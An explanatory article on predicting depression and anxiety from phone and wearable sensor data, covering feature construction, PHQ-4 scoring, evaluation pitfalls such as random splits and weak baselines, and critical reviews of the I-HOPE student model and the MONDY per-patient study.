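# Transparency and Personalisation in AI Mental Health Risk Prediction from Phone and Wearable Data

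## How phone and watch data become a mental health prediction

Passive sensing means collecting data on a person's behaviour or physiology from a phone or wearable device without asking them to do anything. A phone can log location, movement and each screen unlock, and a watch adds heart rate and more detailed sleep data. Using such data to describe someone's mental state or behaviour is called digital phenotyping. In mental health, the aim is usually to estimate how depressed or anxious a person is, or soon will be, during the long gaps between appointments.

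The field grew largely out of small American studies. *StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) ran a sensing app for a ten-week term on phones carried by 48 students in one programming class at Dartmouth College. Students who slept less scored higher on a depression questionnaire (a correlation of −0.38 at the end of term), and so did students who were around fewer conversations in the daytime (−0.39). These links are modest, since a correlation of −0.38 leaves about 85% of the variation between students unexplained. *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (Saeb, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) followed 40 adults for two weeks and found stronger links with location, up to −0.63 for the regularity of a person's daily movements. Its model separated people with symptoms from people without at 86.5% accuracy, but only 18 participants had usable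 location data, nine in each group. *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb, Lattie and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis on 48 students over ten weeks and found the same links, but weaker, between −0.43 and −0.46.

### From a week of signals to a score

In the seventh week of term, a hypothetical student's phone logs her position every five minutes, the rate that Saeb and colleagues used in 2015, producing about 2,000 readings. A program calculates her speed at each reading and sets aside those above 1 km/h as travel. It groups the remaining readings into places, adding places until every reading is within 500 metres of the centre of its place. It then labels the place where she mostly is between midnight and 6 a.m. as home. This method would mislabel the home of someone who works nights, and on a compact campus a circle with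 a 500-metre radius could include the dormitory, the library and the dining hall.

The next step is to turn the places into features, the numbers that a model receives. One feature is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. If the student spends 80% of the week at home and 20% in class buildings, her entropy is 0.50. If she divides her time evenly between the two, it is 0.69, the maximum for two places. Dividing by that maximum gives a normalised value, which is 0.72 for the 80/20 split and 1 for the even split. A low value means that she spent most of the week in a few places, and in the 2015 data low values were associated with more depressive symptoms.

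Sleep is harder to estimate because a phone has no sensor for it. Wang and colleagues estimated sleep duration from a weighted sum of four signals (light, phone use, stillness and sound) and came within about 32 minutes of the true figure. To measure movement, their software labelled the accelerometer signal every two seconds as stationary, walking, running, driving or cycling, then counted the ten-minute stretches with enough movement. Screen unlocks only need to be counted, and the watch's heart rate readings are averaged over each day or night.

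A week of data is summarised in seven rows, one for each day. Wednesday's row might list 5.5 hours of sleep, 81% of the day at home, 40 active minutes, 94 unlocks and an average heart rate of 71. Many days are excluded before analysis. In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) followed 24 students for up to a year and began with 8,218 data points. They dropped days without a mood rating, days with too little sensor data and several months affected by server problems, which left 2,786. The missing data may not be random because, as they note, people with depressive symptoms may be less likely to keep answering questions over long periods.

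A model then turns the rows into a predicted score. In its simplest form, linear regression, the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With made-up weights, the predicted score might be 8 − 0.7 × (average hours of sleep) + 2.5 × (share of time at home). A week with 7.5 hours of sleep and half the time at home gives 4.0. The student's seventh week, with 6 hours and 80%, gives 5.8. Real weights come from fitting, in which a computer searches for the values that bring predictions closest to the scores past participants reported. Many recent studies instead use XGBoost, which builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by those before it. XGBoost can capture a pattern such as "short sleep matters only after several days at home", but nobody can follow its calculation by eye.

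### What the score measures

Researchers nearly always use questionnaire scores as the ground truth for fitting and testing these models. StudentLife used the PHQ-9, which has nine items on depression symptoms and a total score from 0 to 27. Several newer student studies use the PHQ-4, which has two items on depression (the PHQ-2) and two on anxiety (the GAD-2). On both questionnaires, people rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, choosing 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day).

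| Part | Item |
|---|---|
| PHQ-2 | Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless |
| PHQ-2 | Little interest or pleasure in doing things |
| GAD-2 | Feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge |
| GAD-2 | Not being able to stop or control worrying |

The total runs from 0 to 12, and researchers often divide it into bands, though not always at the same cutoffs. *Co-occurring health behaviors and mental health outcomes*, a study of older Americans, uses the standard bands. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses different bands, taken from I-HOPE, an earlier interpretable model for students.

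| Band | Standard PHQ-4 total | Total in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| Mild | 3–5 | 4–6 |
| Moderate | 6–8 | 7–9 |
| Severe | 9–12 | 10–12 |

The invented student's predicted score of 5.8, rounded to 6, is moderate by the standard bands and mild by the others. Similarly, two studies that report how well they recognise "severe" students may use different score ranges for "severe".

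Neither set of bands is a diagnosis. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of Mental Health among University Students* reports that a PHQ-2 cutoff of 3 or more correctly identifies 83% of people with major depressive disorder and 92% of people without it. A sensor model that reproduced every PHQ-2 answer would therefore still miss 17% of people with the disorder. People also differ in how they show and report symptoms, which *Beyond Detection* gives as a likely reason models do badly in mixed populations. Two students with the same sleep and movement patterns may answer the questionnaire differently, and sensor data cannot capture that difference.

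Some studies predict self-ratings that are quicker to complete than the PHQ. They collect these ratings through ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which the phone prompts people for a brief rating during daily life. Phanord and colleagues, for instance, asked participants once a day to rate their sadness, happiness, interest, irritability and stress from 0 to 100.

### Present state, future state and change

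Detection, the usual term in computer science for recognising a present state, uses data from the past few days to estimate the score a person would give now. Forecasting uses data up to today to estimate the score at a later date, and the time between those two dates is the forecast horizon. Detection could spare people some questionnaires, but only forecasting could give anyone time to act before a decline.

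The boundary is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Feng and colleagues used one week of sensor data to forecast the PHQ-4 band at the end of the following week. But the PHQ-4 covers the past two weeks, including the week of sensor data, so part of what their models forecast had already happened.

Detecting change is a separate problem. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a person's known earlier score and estimates whether the score at least 50 days later is lower, the same or higher. It scores depression and anxiety separately, each from 0 to 6, and counts any difference as a change, so a student who moves one answer from "not at all" to "several days" is classed as worse. Change is often useful for a clinician to know about, but a model can be good at telling depressed students from others and still be unable to detect when a student in either group gets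 worse.

### Measures of success

Suppose 10 of 100 students score above a cut-off. A model flags 7 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, for a total of 16. The first six rows of the table use this example, and the last two use three students with true scores of 2, 4 and 9 and predicted scores of 3, 5 and 7.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all students whom the model classifies correctly | 7 + 81 of 100 = 88% |
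| Sensitivity | Share of students above the cut-off whom the model flags | 7 of 10 = 70% |
| Specificity | Share of students below the cut-off whom it does not flag | 81 of 90 = 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (70% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged students who really are above the cut-off | 7 of 16 = 44% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a random student above the cut-off gets a higher risk score than a random student below it; 0.5 is guessing | Right order in 765 of 900 possible pairs = 0.85 |
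| Mean absolute error | Average size of the error, in points | (1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1.33 |
| R² | Share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for | 1 − 6/26 = 0.77 |

In the R² example, 6 is the sum of the model's squared errors, and 26 is what that sum would be if the model predicted the average score, 5, for everyone. Predicting the average therefore gives an R² of 0, and a negative R² means the model did worse than that.

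Plain accuracy is misleading when most people are well. A program that flagged nobody among the 100 students would be 90% accurate, better than the model in the table, but would miss everyone who needed help. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss. Real data are also lopsided. Of the 24,778 samples that Feng and colleagues used, 62% fell in the normal band and 4% in the severe one, so a program that always answered "normal" would be right 62% of the time.

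### Known people, new people and the future

These measures depend on which records the researchers held out for testing. A random split assigns records to training or testing by chance, so Tuesday and Thursday of the student's week may be in the training data while Wednesday is in the test data. This only tests whether the model can fill in a random missing day for a person it already has data on. A participant-disjoint split keeps all of the test participants' records out of training, so it measures performance on new people. In a time-ordered split, the model is trained on a person's earlier records and tested on later ones. This most closely matches the situation of a clinic that has followed a patient for some months and wants to predict the next few weeks.

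How the data are split into training and test sets can decide the result. Phanord and colleagues trained one pooled model on all their students, without identifying any of them. Under a random split, which can put the same student's data in both sets, its R² lay between 0.14 and 0.38, depending on the mood item. When they held out whole participants, the same kind of model scored between −0.11 and 0.01, at best about as well as predicting the average. This is probably because habits can identify a student. If a certain amount of time at home and number of phone unlocks are typical of one student, and that student is usually cheerful, the model can predict "cheerful" without finding any general link between behaviour and mood.

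Other studies have had the same problem. *Using Smartphone Sensor Paradata and Personalized Machine Learning Models* reports that Saeb and colleagues examined the testing methods of 64 passive sensing studies and found that 45% had used a method that overstated what their models could do. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* used a stricter test, training models on 195 people with depression and testing them on 50 others. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about momentary feelings. This is evidence of a real signal, but a model that might affect care needs to do more than beat chance.

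### The need for a baseline

A baseline is a simple prediction made without sensor data, such as the person's own average or most recent score. A model has to beat it to show that the phone data improve the prediction. Suppose a student's PHQ-4 totals over five surveys are 5, 6, 5, 4 and 5. Guessing 5 every time gives a mean absolute error of 0.4. A sensor model with an error of 0.6 on the same student would look precise but would be less accurate than that guess.

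When Phanord and colleagues added each participant's identity to the pooled model, R² under a random split rose to between 0.18 and 0.49. When they removed the behavioural data and kept only identity, the model could do little more than predict each student's usual mood, yet R² was between 0.17 and 0.50. A year of data on movement, sleep and phone use had added almost nothing to the predictions beyond what identity provided.

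Their results for separate models, one per student, show how the scoring method can hide this. With all students' predictions pooled, R² reached 0.22 to 0.54, the best figures in the study. But a baseline without behavioural data reached 0.16 to 0.50, because getting each student's average right already accounts for much of the difference between students. When R² was instead averaged across the separate test rounds, it was negative for the behavioural models (−0.16 to −0.06) and slightly less so for the baseline (−0.08 to −0.04). The researchers suggest that about 116 usable days per student may have been too few for separate models. A high R² for a personalised model is hard to interpret without knowing what the person's own average would have scored.

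### Forms of personalisation

The case for personalisation is still strong, because the same reading can mean different things for different people. In *PULSE*, which describes their work with cancer survivors, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) observe that an hour on the phone late at night is routine for one person but a warning sign for another. The mildest form of personalisation is to express each feature relative to what is normal for that person, for example as two hours less sleep than usual rather than six hours of sleep.

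Researchers can also train a separate model for each person, so that phone unlocks can matter in one student's model and sleep in another's. People do seem to differ this much. In the separate models Phanord and colleagues trained, unlocks were the top predictor of happiness more often than any other feature, yet they ranked among the top four features for only half of the students. However, each model has only one person's history to learn from, and that history may include few or no severe episodes.

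A shared model with personal terms is a compromise that learns general patterns from everyone and adds something specific to each participant, such as an identity label or a user embedding (a short list of numbers adjusted for each person during training). Feng and colleagues found that embeddings raised the macro-F1 of their neural networks by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each band, then averages over the bands, so rare bands count as much as common ones. They trained on the first 70% of each student's records and tested on the last 20%, so the gain applies to later records from students already in the training data. Some of the gain may still come from learning students' usual levels, as with the identity-only baseline. A person who joins later has no embedding until the model has trained on some of their data.

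Fine-tuning takes a trained pooled model and briefly continues its training on one person's records. This needs less personal data than training a model from scratch, but a few unusual weeks can skew the result. Another approach uses data from similar people. Ji and colleagues describe earlier work that grouped individuals whose symptoms related to their movements in the same way. They also describe work that used collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations, to find which features matter for a given person based on participants who behave similarly.

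With most of these methods, a person must fill in questionnaires for some time before the model is useful to them, even though passive sensing was meant to reduce that work.

### Meanings of transparency

In the simplest sense, a model is transparent when a person can follow its calculation. The two-feature sum above is interpretable because anyone can see that lost sleep raised the student's score by about one point and extra time at home raised it by 0.75. A single small decision tree is also interpretable. Phanord and colleagues chose XGBoost partly for its interpretable decision structures, but XGBoost adds together hundreds of trees, which is too many for a reader to follow.

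For models beyond that point, researchers attach a post hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after training. Permutation importance, a common tool, shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much worse the model performs. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the gap between a particular prediction and the average prediction, so a student might see "short sleep: +0.9". Language models can supply a written rationale instead, and OAK-Mind gives one with every answer. Any of these explanations should be checked for faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what actually produced the prediction. A fluent paragraph about poor sleep could accompany a prediction that depended on something else. Even a faithful explanation doesn't show that the prediction is right. Phanord and colleagues, for example, computed SHAP values for behavioural features that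 barely improved their identity-based model's predictions.

Transparency can also mean that scientists publish their data, their analysis plan and a full account of how they tested the model. Outsiders can then discover whether an impressive figure came from a random split. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning With Wearables* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of people with diagnosed disorders and found open data in 13. Only one study had externally validated its model, which means testing it on data from a separate source.

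### The scale of current research

There are many studies, but most are small. The median in the review by Shen and colleagues was about 60 participants, and 45% of the studies collected data for a week or less, which is shorter than the two weeks a PHQ score covers. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* covers 57 studies, of which 34 enrolled 50 people or fewer. Of the 16 studies in *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, 11 used the same public dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Few datasets are larger, and much of the work on students uses two of them: the College Experience Study, which followed 215 Dartmouth students over five years, and GLOBEM, which has four yearly rounds of phone and wearable data. The US government's health research agency ARPA-H has now set aside up to $139.4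 million for objective measures and new treatments in behavioural health, including an award to a company that will link wearable data to health records. The agency also funds a University of Southern California project that will combine brain activity, sleep and smartphone use to predict depression and suicide risk among students, according to Keck School of Medicine's *USC researchers to develop AI-powered platform to predict depression, suicide risk* (2026).

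## I-HOPE, an interpretable student model that reports 91% accuracy

I-HOPE (Interpretable Hierarchical Model for Personalized Mental Health Prediction) is a 2025 model that estimates which of four PHQ-4 bands a college student is in. Its developers report 91% accuracy, compared with 60%, 65% and 70% for three baseline models. They call it interpretable because it sums up a student's behaviour in five everyday categories before making a prediction. If both claims held up, a college counselling service could find struggling students early and see why the model flagged them.

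### The College Experience Study

I-HOPE uses data from the College Experience Study, which followed two cohorts of first-year students at Dartmouth College between 2017 and 2022. According to *Mental Health and Behavior of College Students During the Early Phases*, 219 students agreed to share phone data, but two dropped out almost immediately, one because of an incompatible phone. I-HOPE's developers give the resulting total of 217. Researchers who work from the public dataset usually count 215.

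The students ran an app on their own phones that recorded movement, physical activity, sleep and phone use hour by hour. Once a week, at a random time, the app also sent them a short survey that included the PHQ-4. This produced a much longer record than most studies have. *Unlocking Mental Health* (2025), an earlier analysis by the I-HOPE team, had 213,360 data points from 214 students, or almost 1,000 each, after removing implausible data such as days with more than 16 hours of phone use. *Capturing the College Experience* (2024), the study's main paper, reports that frequent updates to phone operating systems made it hard to keep the data complete over such a long period.

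Depression, anxiety and sedentary time all rose as the pandemic reached the campus in early 2020, midway through the study, according to *Findings* from Dartmouth's StudentLife project. Dartmouth's *Study Tracks Shifts in Student Mental Health During College* (2024) reports that, on average, phone use rose by nearly 33 minutes (19%), physical activity fell by 52 minutes (27%) and stress rose by more than 10%. By 2022 phone use was back to just above its old level and activity had fully recovered, but stress had fallen by less than 2% from its peak. The link between behaviour and stress across the whole group therefore changed between 2020 and 2022, which is a serious problem for any model that learns from one period and predicts in another.

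### From 35 features to four bands

I-HOPE uses 35 of the public dataset's 172 behavioural features. (Ji and colleagues kept 27 for OAK-Mind, but it infers changes in scores, so it is not directly comparable.) I-HOPE's first stage condenses the 35 features into five scores: Leisure, Me Time, Phone Time, Sleep and Social Time. In the second stage, a separate neural network for each student predicts a PHQ-4 band from the five scores.

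The five scores start from a rule that the developers wrote. A made-up rule for Sleep shows how this kind of score works:

Sleep score = (hours slept − average hours) − 0.5 × (hours later to bed than average)

If the average student sleeps 7.5 hours and goes to bed at 1 a.m., a student who sleeps six hours from 3 a.m. scores −1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −2.5, and one who sleeps eight hours from midnight scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. I-HOPE then trains a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to reproduce these hand-made scores from the same features.

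The argument for giving each student a separate network is that people differ. Feng and colleagues found that the importance of sleep duration for individual students in this dataset ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of time spent on foot from 0.02 to 0.98. Some of this variation is probably noise, though. A value of 0.98 would mean that one student's mental health could be predicted almost entirely from time on foot. It is more likely that the model was fitted too closely to a small number of records.

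Feng and colleagues prepared only about 115 samples per student. Across all students, just 982 samples are in the severe band, an average of fewer than five per student. A network trained only on one student's records cannot learn to predict a band that the student has never reported, so it cannot predict a first severe episode, which a counsellor would most want to know about.

### What the 91% could include

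The three baselines are weak. Always predicting "normal" would be right for 62% of the samples prepared by Feng and colleagues, about as good as the baselines that score 60% and 65%. Always predicting each student's most common band would be a harder baseline to beat. If one student were normal in 95 of 100 surveys and another were mild in 85 of 100, this method would be right 90% of the time without any phone data. Real students may be less consistent, but I-HOPE's 91% means little until someone calculates how accurate this method is for them.

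The developers also split the records at random into training and test data. The students answered the PHQ-4 every week, but it asks about the previous two weeks, so consecutive answers overlap by one week. If one answer is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the network has already learned from an answer about one of the two weeks it has to predict.

A larger problem arises when a student's mood and routine both change for an outside reason. In the invented example below, phone use and activity follow the average changes at Dartmouth, but the PHQ-4 bands are made up.

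| Period | Surveys | Phone use per day | Active time per day | PHQ-4 band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On campus before the pandemic | 12 | 174 min | 193 min | Normal in all 12 |
| At home during the pandemic | 12 | 207 min | 141 min | Moderate in all 12 |
| Back on campus | 6 | 176 min | 196 min | Moderate in 4, normal in 2 |

Suppose a researcher takes the first 24 surveys, picks 18 at random for training and keeps six for testing. The model can learn a rule such as "more than 190 minutes of phone use means moderate" and get all six test surveys right. But this rule only separates the pandemic from the time before it. Within either period, the student's weekly phone use could be unrelated to her mood. When she returns to campus, her phone use drops and the rule predicts "normal" for all six weeks, which is right for two and wrong for the four moderate ones.

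Predicting that she would repeat her previous answer would have been right for 22 of the 23 surveys that followed her first one in those two periods, and wrong only in the week when her mood changed. Even a time-ordered split exposes the problem only if the test period includes a change in circumstances. If the researcher had tested the model on the last few surveys of the pandemic period, the phone rule would still have scored 100%.

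Data preparation could have raised the figure further. Researchers often oversample rare bands, adding copies or close imitations of the rare records so that the model sees more of them. If they do this before splitting the data, near-copies of the same severe week can land in both the training and test sets. Using the test records' PHQ-4 scores to choose features would also inflate the accuracy. Including the test weeks in population averages would probably matter less, since one student's weeks barely change an average over more than 200 people. The 91% figure does not show whether these steps were confined to the training data, or how much of the result comes from recognising the period.

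### Tests on later records

The closest thing to a replication is a study by Feng and colleagues, one of whom also worked on I-HOPE. They compared several forecasting models, including I-HOPE's type of neural network, which scored 66.6% on the last fifth of each student's records. They also measured how much each model gained from knowing which student a record came from, and subtracting that gain gives the network's results without student identity. One of their language models answered "normal" every time, so its results provide a baseline.

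| Measure | I-HOPE's network with student identity | Without student identity | Always "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Sensitivity, normal | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| Sensitivity, mild | 47% | 1% | 0% |
| Sensitivity, moderate | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitivity, severe | 49% | 0% | 0% |

Without student identity, the network predicted "normal" almost every time and found none of the moderate or severe records. It no longer outperformed the simplest possible baseline. Another network in the comparison found 29% of the severe records without identity, but only 4% of its severe flags were correct. About 5% of the test records were severe, so flagging records at random would have worked just as well.

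With student identity as an input, the network's results for the severe band look much better. The percentages correspond to finding 117 of 238 severe records, with only ten false alarms. Severe scores are probably concentrated in a few students, whom the network learned to recognise. That could still be useful, because a student who has often scored in the severe band may well do so again, but the counselling service would already know that history from the student's earlier questionnaires. The 121 severe records that the network missed may include many from students with no such history, although Feng and colleagues do not break the results down this way.

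The drop from 91% to 66.6% cannot be attributed to the random split alone, because the two tests also differed in other ways. I-HOPE estimates a student's present band, whereas Feng and colleagues forecast the band a week ahead. They also trained one shared network with a user embedding for each student, instead of a separate network for each. The forecast horizon probably explains little of the gap. When they gave their two best neural networks more days of data, up to the full two weeks, accuracy was no higher than with one week, though they did not repeat this check with I-HOPE's network. The effect of sharing one network is unknown because they did not test separate networks.

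The students' scores also shifted over time. About 64% of the earlier records were in the normal band, compared with 55% of the last fifth. A random split would have hidden this shift by giving the training and test sets nearly the same mix of bands. A counselling service would have to handle such shifts, since it can only train a model on past records.

Feng and colleagues did not report a baseline that repeats each student's last answer, but one of their experiments may come close. They showed language models a recent record from the student, labelled with its band, and asked for a forecast. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 59.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 59.7%, and the two models' sensitivities differed by no more than about one percentage point in any band. Two models from different companies would be unlikely to agree so closely if they based their forecasts on the sensor data. Probably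 both mostly copied the label they were shown. If so, repeating an old answer scores about 60%, and I-HOPE's network adds roughly seven points.

A more favourable result on the same students is weaker evidence. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students*, built a depression model on data from the original StudentLife study and then applied it to the College Experience Study. Its accuracy was 72.3% without adjustment and 83.9% after fine-tuning. However, students' recent ratings of their own mood were among the model's most important inputs, so the high accuracy may come more from what students reported than from what their phones recorded. Liu and Qian call their original result of 87.4% overoptimistic because they tested the model on only seven students.

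### What the five categories explain

I-HOPE's claim to be interpretable depends on its five categories and on the importance that the random forest gives to each feature within them. But the forest is trained to reproduce the developers' scores. In the made-up Sleep rule above, an hour of lost sleep counts twice as much as an hour's delay in going to bed, so a forest trained on that rule would tend to rank sleep duration above bedtime. If the developers reversed the weights, the ranking would tend to reverse too, even if every student's sleep and mood stayed the same. The importances accurately describe the first stage, though printing the developers' rule would do so more simply and exactly. They are not evidence about which behaviours go with depression or anxiety.

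The category names are also interpretations. One feature in the dataset is the share of time at home when the phone picks up activity or sound. This could mean a visit from friends, a film or a noisy roommate. Time in another student's dormitory might be spent socialising or working on a problem set. A designer has to assign each feature to a category, and a label such as "Social Time" can imply more certainty than the data support.

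The second stage, a neural network, is harder to follow. It passes the five scores through layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function at each layer, so no single number measures how much Sleep affected the prediction. Low sleep might raise the predicted band when Social Time is also low and make no difference otherwise. The five categories make the network's inputs readable, but they don't explain how it gets from those inputs to a prediction of "moderate".

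Suppose I-HOPE rates a student as moderate, with a low Sleep score, low Social Time and high Phone Time. A counsellor could see that the phone recorded an unusual week and ask the student about it. The student might explain that she had been up late with a sick roommate or had left her phone at home. This is a reasonable start to a conversation, and five familiar words are easier to discuss than 35 features.

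The counsellor could not tell whether poor sleep had led to the "moderate" result. She also could not tell whether the network had responded to this week's behaviour or had given the student's usual band, and the results of Feng and colleagues make the second possibility a real concern. She needs to know which it was to decide whether to call the student today. A "normal" result should also not reassure her about suicide risk, because the PHQ-4 has no question about suicidal thoughts.

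The developers could improve on this while keeping the five categories. Since each network has only five inputs, they could vary the Sleep score while holding the other four fixed and show the counsellor where the predicted band changes. This would accurately describe the network's behaviour, but it would not show that better sleep would help the student.

A simpler model could also replace the network. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that condensing the features does not reduce accuracy, since I-HOPE's network and most of the traditional models did better with the five categories than with all 35 features. They also tested logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and a personal starting level for each student, so a counsellor could see how much of an estimate came from the past week and how much from the student's usual level. It was right 61.5% of the time, five percentage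 points less than I-HOPE's network. It found 66% of the severe records, compared with the network's 49%, but only 32% of its severe flags were correct, compared with 92% of the network's. A service with enough staff to check on students who turn out to be fine might prefer the simpler model.

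## The MONDY study, one model per patient with depression

In MONDY, a German study of adults with recurrent depression, researchers built a separate model for each patient, as I-HOPE's developers did for students. They tested each model only on days after those it had learned from, and compared its predictions with the patient's own average. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Leimhofer, 2026) reports that the models beat that average for most patients, though usually by a small margin.

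### A year of evening ratings

The university hospital in Frankfurt recruited 15 adults. For up to a year they wore a Samsung watch, ran the iTrackDepression app on their phones and answered the two PHQ-2 questions every evening. They marked each answer on a line from 0 (never) to 10 (all the time), so the daily total runs from 0 to 20 instead of the usual 0 to 6. The app also asked for voice recordings of 30 to 60 seconds, so not all of the data were passive. The researchers excluded four patients who gave fewer than 90 valid ratings, leaving 11.

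From the recordings and sensor data, the researchers calculated 130 features in 12 groups:

- activity, in three groups: its intensity, its daily rhythm and how fragmented it was
- phone use, in four groups: calls, app data traffic, time in messaging apps and time in social media apps
- heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies), sleep duration and voice
- gaps in the data
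- the calendar: day of the week, month and days since the study began

MONDY paired each evening's rating with features from the previous night and that day, so the models estimated how a patient felt that evening from what they had done over the preceding day. This is detection of a current state, even though the models were always trained on earlier data.

The researchers trained two models for each patient, an elastic net and a random forest. An elastic net is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks most weights and sets some to zero. Without the penalty, a model with 130 weights could reproduce every rating in 60 days of data without having learned anything. A random forest can also represent thresholds and combinations of variables. The researchers trained both models on at least 60 days, tested them on up to 30 days that followed, then extended the training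 period and tested again. They used ten such splits and repeated the procedure five times from different starting days.

### Small gains for most patients

The table shows how much each model reduced the mean absolute error, in points on the 20-point scale, compared with always predicting the patient's average from the training days. A dagger marks results that did not pass the researchers' test for a reliable gain.

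| Patient | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.09 † |
| F | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| H | −0.05 † | −0.09 † |
| I | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| J | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| K | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| M | 0.04 † | 0.24 |
| N | −0.09 † | −0.33 † |
| O | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The elastic net beat the average for eight of the 11 patients, by 0.05 to 1.23 points. The random forest also beat it for eight, by 0.12 to 1.07 points. Seven patients were in both groups, while patient C gained reliably only from the elastic net and patient M only from the random forest. With so few patients, the share who would benefit in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 90%.

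Most of the gains are tiny. Among the patients with a reliable gain, the median is 0.12 points for the elastic net and 0.25 for the forest, on a scale where moving one answer from 4 to 5 changes the total by a full point. Before the analysis, the researchers had registered that they would examine a patient's model further only if its R² was at least 0.30 and its average error was below 1. No patient's model met both conditions. The researchers then switched to a much less strict requirement, that a model predict better than the patient's average on either measure. Leimhofer reports the change and warns that a model can meet this requirement without being accurate enough for clinical use.

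The test for a reliable gain was probably too easy to pass as well. Ten test periods of up to 30 days can cover most of a year, so five repetitions count many of the same evenings several times. The researchers resampled the test periods as if they were independent, which makes small gains look more certain than they are.

### What the patient's average leaves out

A patient's long-term average predicts their ratings poorly when their depression is lifting or returning. Suppose a patient's ratings averaged 8 during training, then settle around 6 for a month, with a standard deviation of half a point. Predicting the old average is off by about 2 points each night and gives an R² of −16. Predicting 6.5 every night is off by about 0.6 points and gives an R² of −1. That raises R² by 15 and cuts the error by 1.4 points, even though a constant prediction can't distinguish good evenings from bad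 ones.

Patient I's results look similar. The elastic net raised R² by 15.4 and cut the error by 1.23 points, with consistent improvement across the test periods. Patients F, I and K had the largest error reductions with both methods, and both raised their R² by more than 1. Since R² cannot exceed 1, the baseline's R² must have been below zero for these patients, as happens when ratings move away from their earlier average.

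The models could follow such shifts using the calendar features, which the baseline lacked. Even without sensor data, an elastic net can use the number of days since the study began to extend a downward trend, and a random forest can use it to keep its predictions close to the most recent ratings. The models can learn little about seasonal effects from the month, because a patient followed for one year has no data from the same month of an earlier year.

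Leimhofer also thinks that elapsed time probably captured gradual changes in symptoms, especially in the elastic nets. But the study doesn't compare its models with one that uses only the date, or with the patient's average over the past week. Either comparison would show how much the phone and watch data contributed. Patients' behaviour may well have changed along with their mood, in which case the sensors would have picked up some of the change too.

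A patient's own average is harder to beat over a shorter period, because their usual level has less time to change. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studied 242 outpatients in Berlin, mostly with depression or anxiety disorders. The patients rated feelings such as sadness, fear and guilt eight times a day for two weeks. The best model had an average error of 0.596 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 0.600 for predicting each patient's own average. The study also had no recordings of voice or app use, which may be another reason its results differ from MONDY's.

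### Whether transparency costs accuracy

There is a good argument that readable models should be less accurate. A model simple enough for a person to follow must leave out most of the ways features can combine. A flexible model can also match a simple one wherever the simple one is right, so with unlimited data it should be at least as accurate.

But one patient's data are limited, and a flexible model can more easily mistake a coincidence for a pattern. Researchers also do much of the work before fitting a model, by turning raw signals into features such as hours of sleep, and a weighted sum of those features may capture most of what is left to learn. Readable models are also easier to correct, because anyone who sees a large weight on "days since the study began" knows to check what the sensors contribute.

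In MONDY, the forest had the lower error for six patients and the elastic net for five. Averaged over all 11, the forest improved on the baseline by 0.26 points and the elastic net by 0.23. The forest's largest advantages over the elastic net were just under 0.2 points, for patients K, M and O. For patient N, the forest's error was 0.24 points higher. Choosing the elastic net, a linear model, would therefore have increased no patient's error by more than 0.2 points out of 20.

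Hammelrath and colleagues also found little difference between types of model. When they trained on all patients together and used only sensor, time and weather data, linear regression had an error of 0.937, a random forest 0.932 and a neural network 0.936. Adding six facts about each patient, such as age, type of phone and whether they took psychiatric medication, reduced the forest's error to 0.846 but the linear model's only to 0.921. The forest's advantage nearly disappeared on patients the models had never seen, where its error was 0.931 and the linear model's was 0.934, both worse than guessing the overall average. The forest had probably used combinations of the six facts to identify individual patients.

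In a study of psychosis, *Forecasting mental states in schizophrenia using digital phenotyping data*, Jean, Guay Hottin and Orban (2025) compared two models that are both hard to interpret. The models used phone data from 62 patients to forecast ten states, such as feeling calm or hearing voices, on four levels from "not at all" to "extremely". XGBoost had a median error of 0.94 levels, compared with 1.08 for a neural network designed for sequences. When they reduced the four levels to two, both models had a median balanced accuracy of 66%. The more complex design therefore brought no benefit, but neither model did well. The error measure gives each of the four levels equal weight, so a program that always answered "a little" would be off by 1, 0, 1 and 2 levels and have an average error of 1.00, which is lower than the neural network's median.

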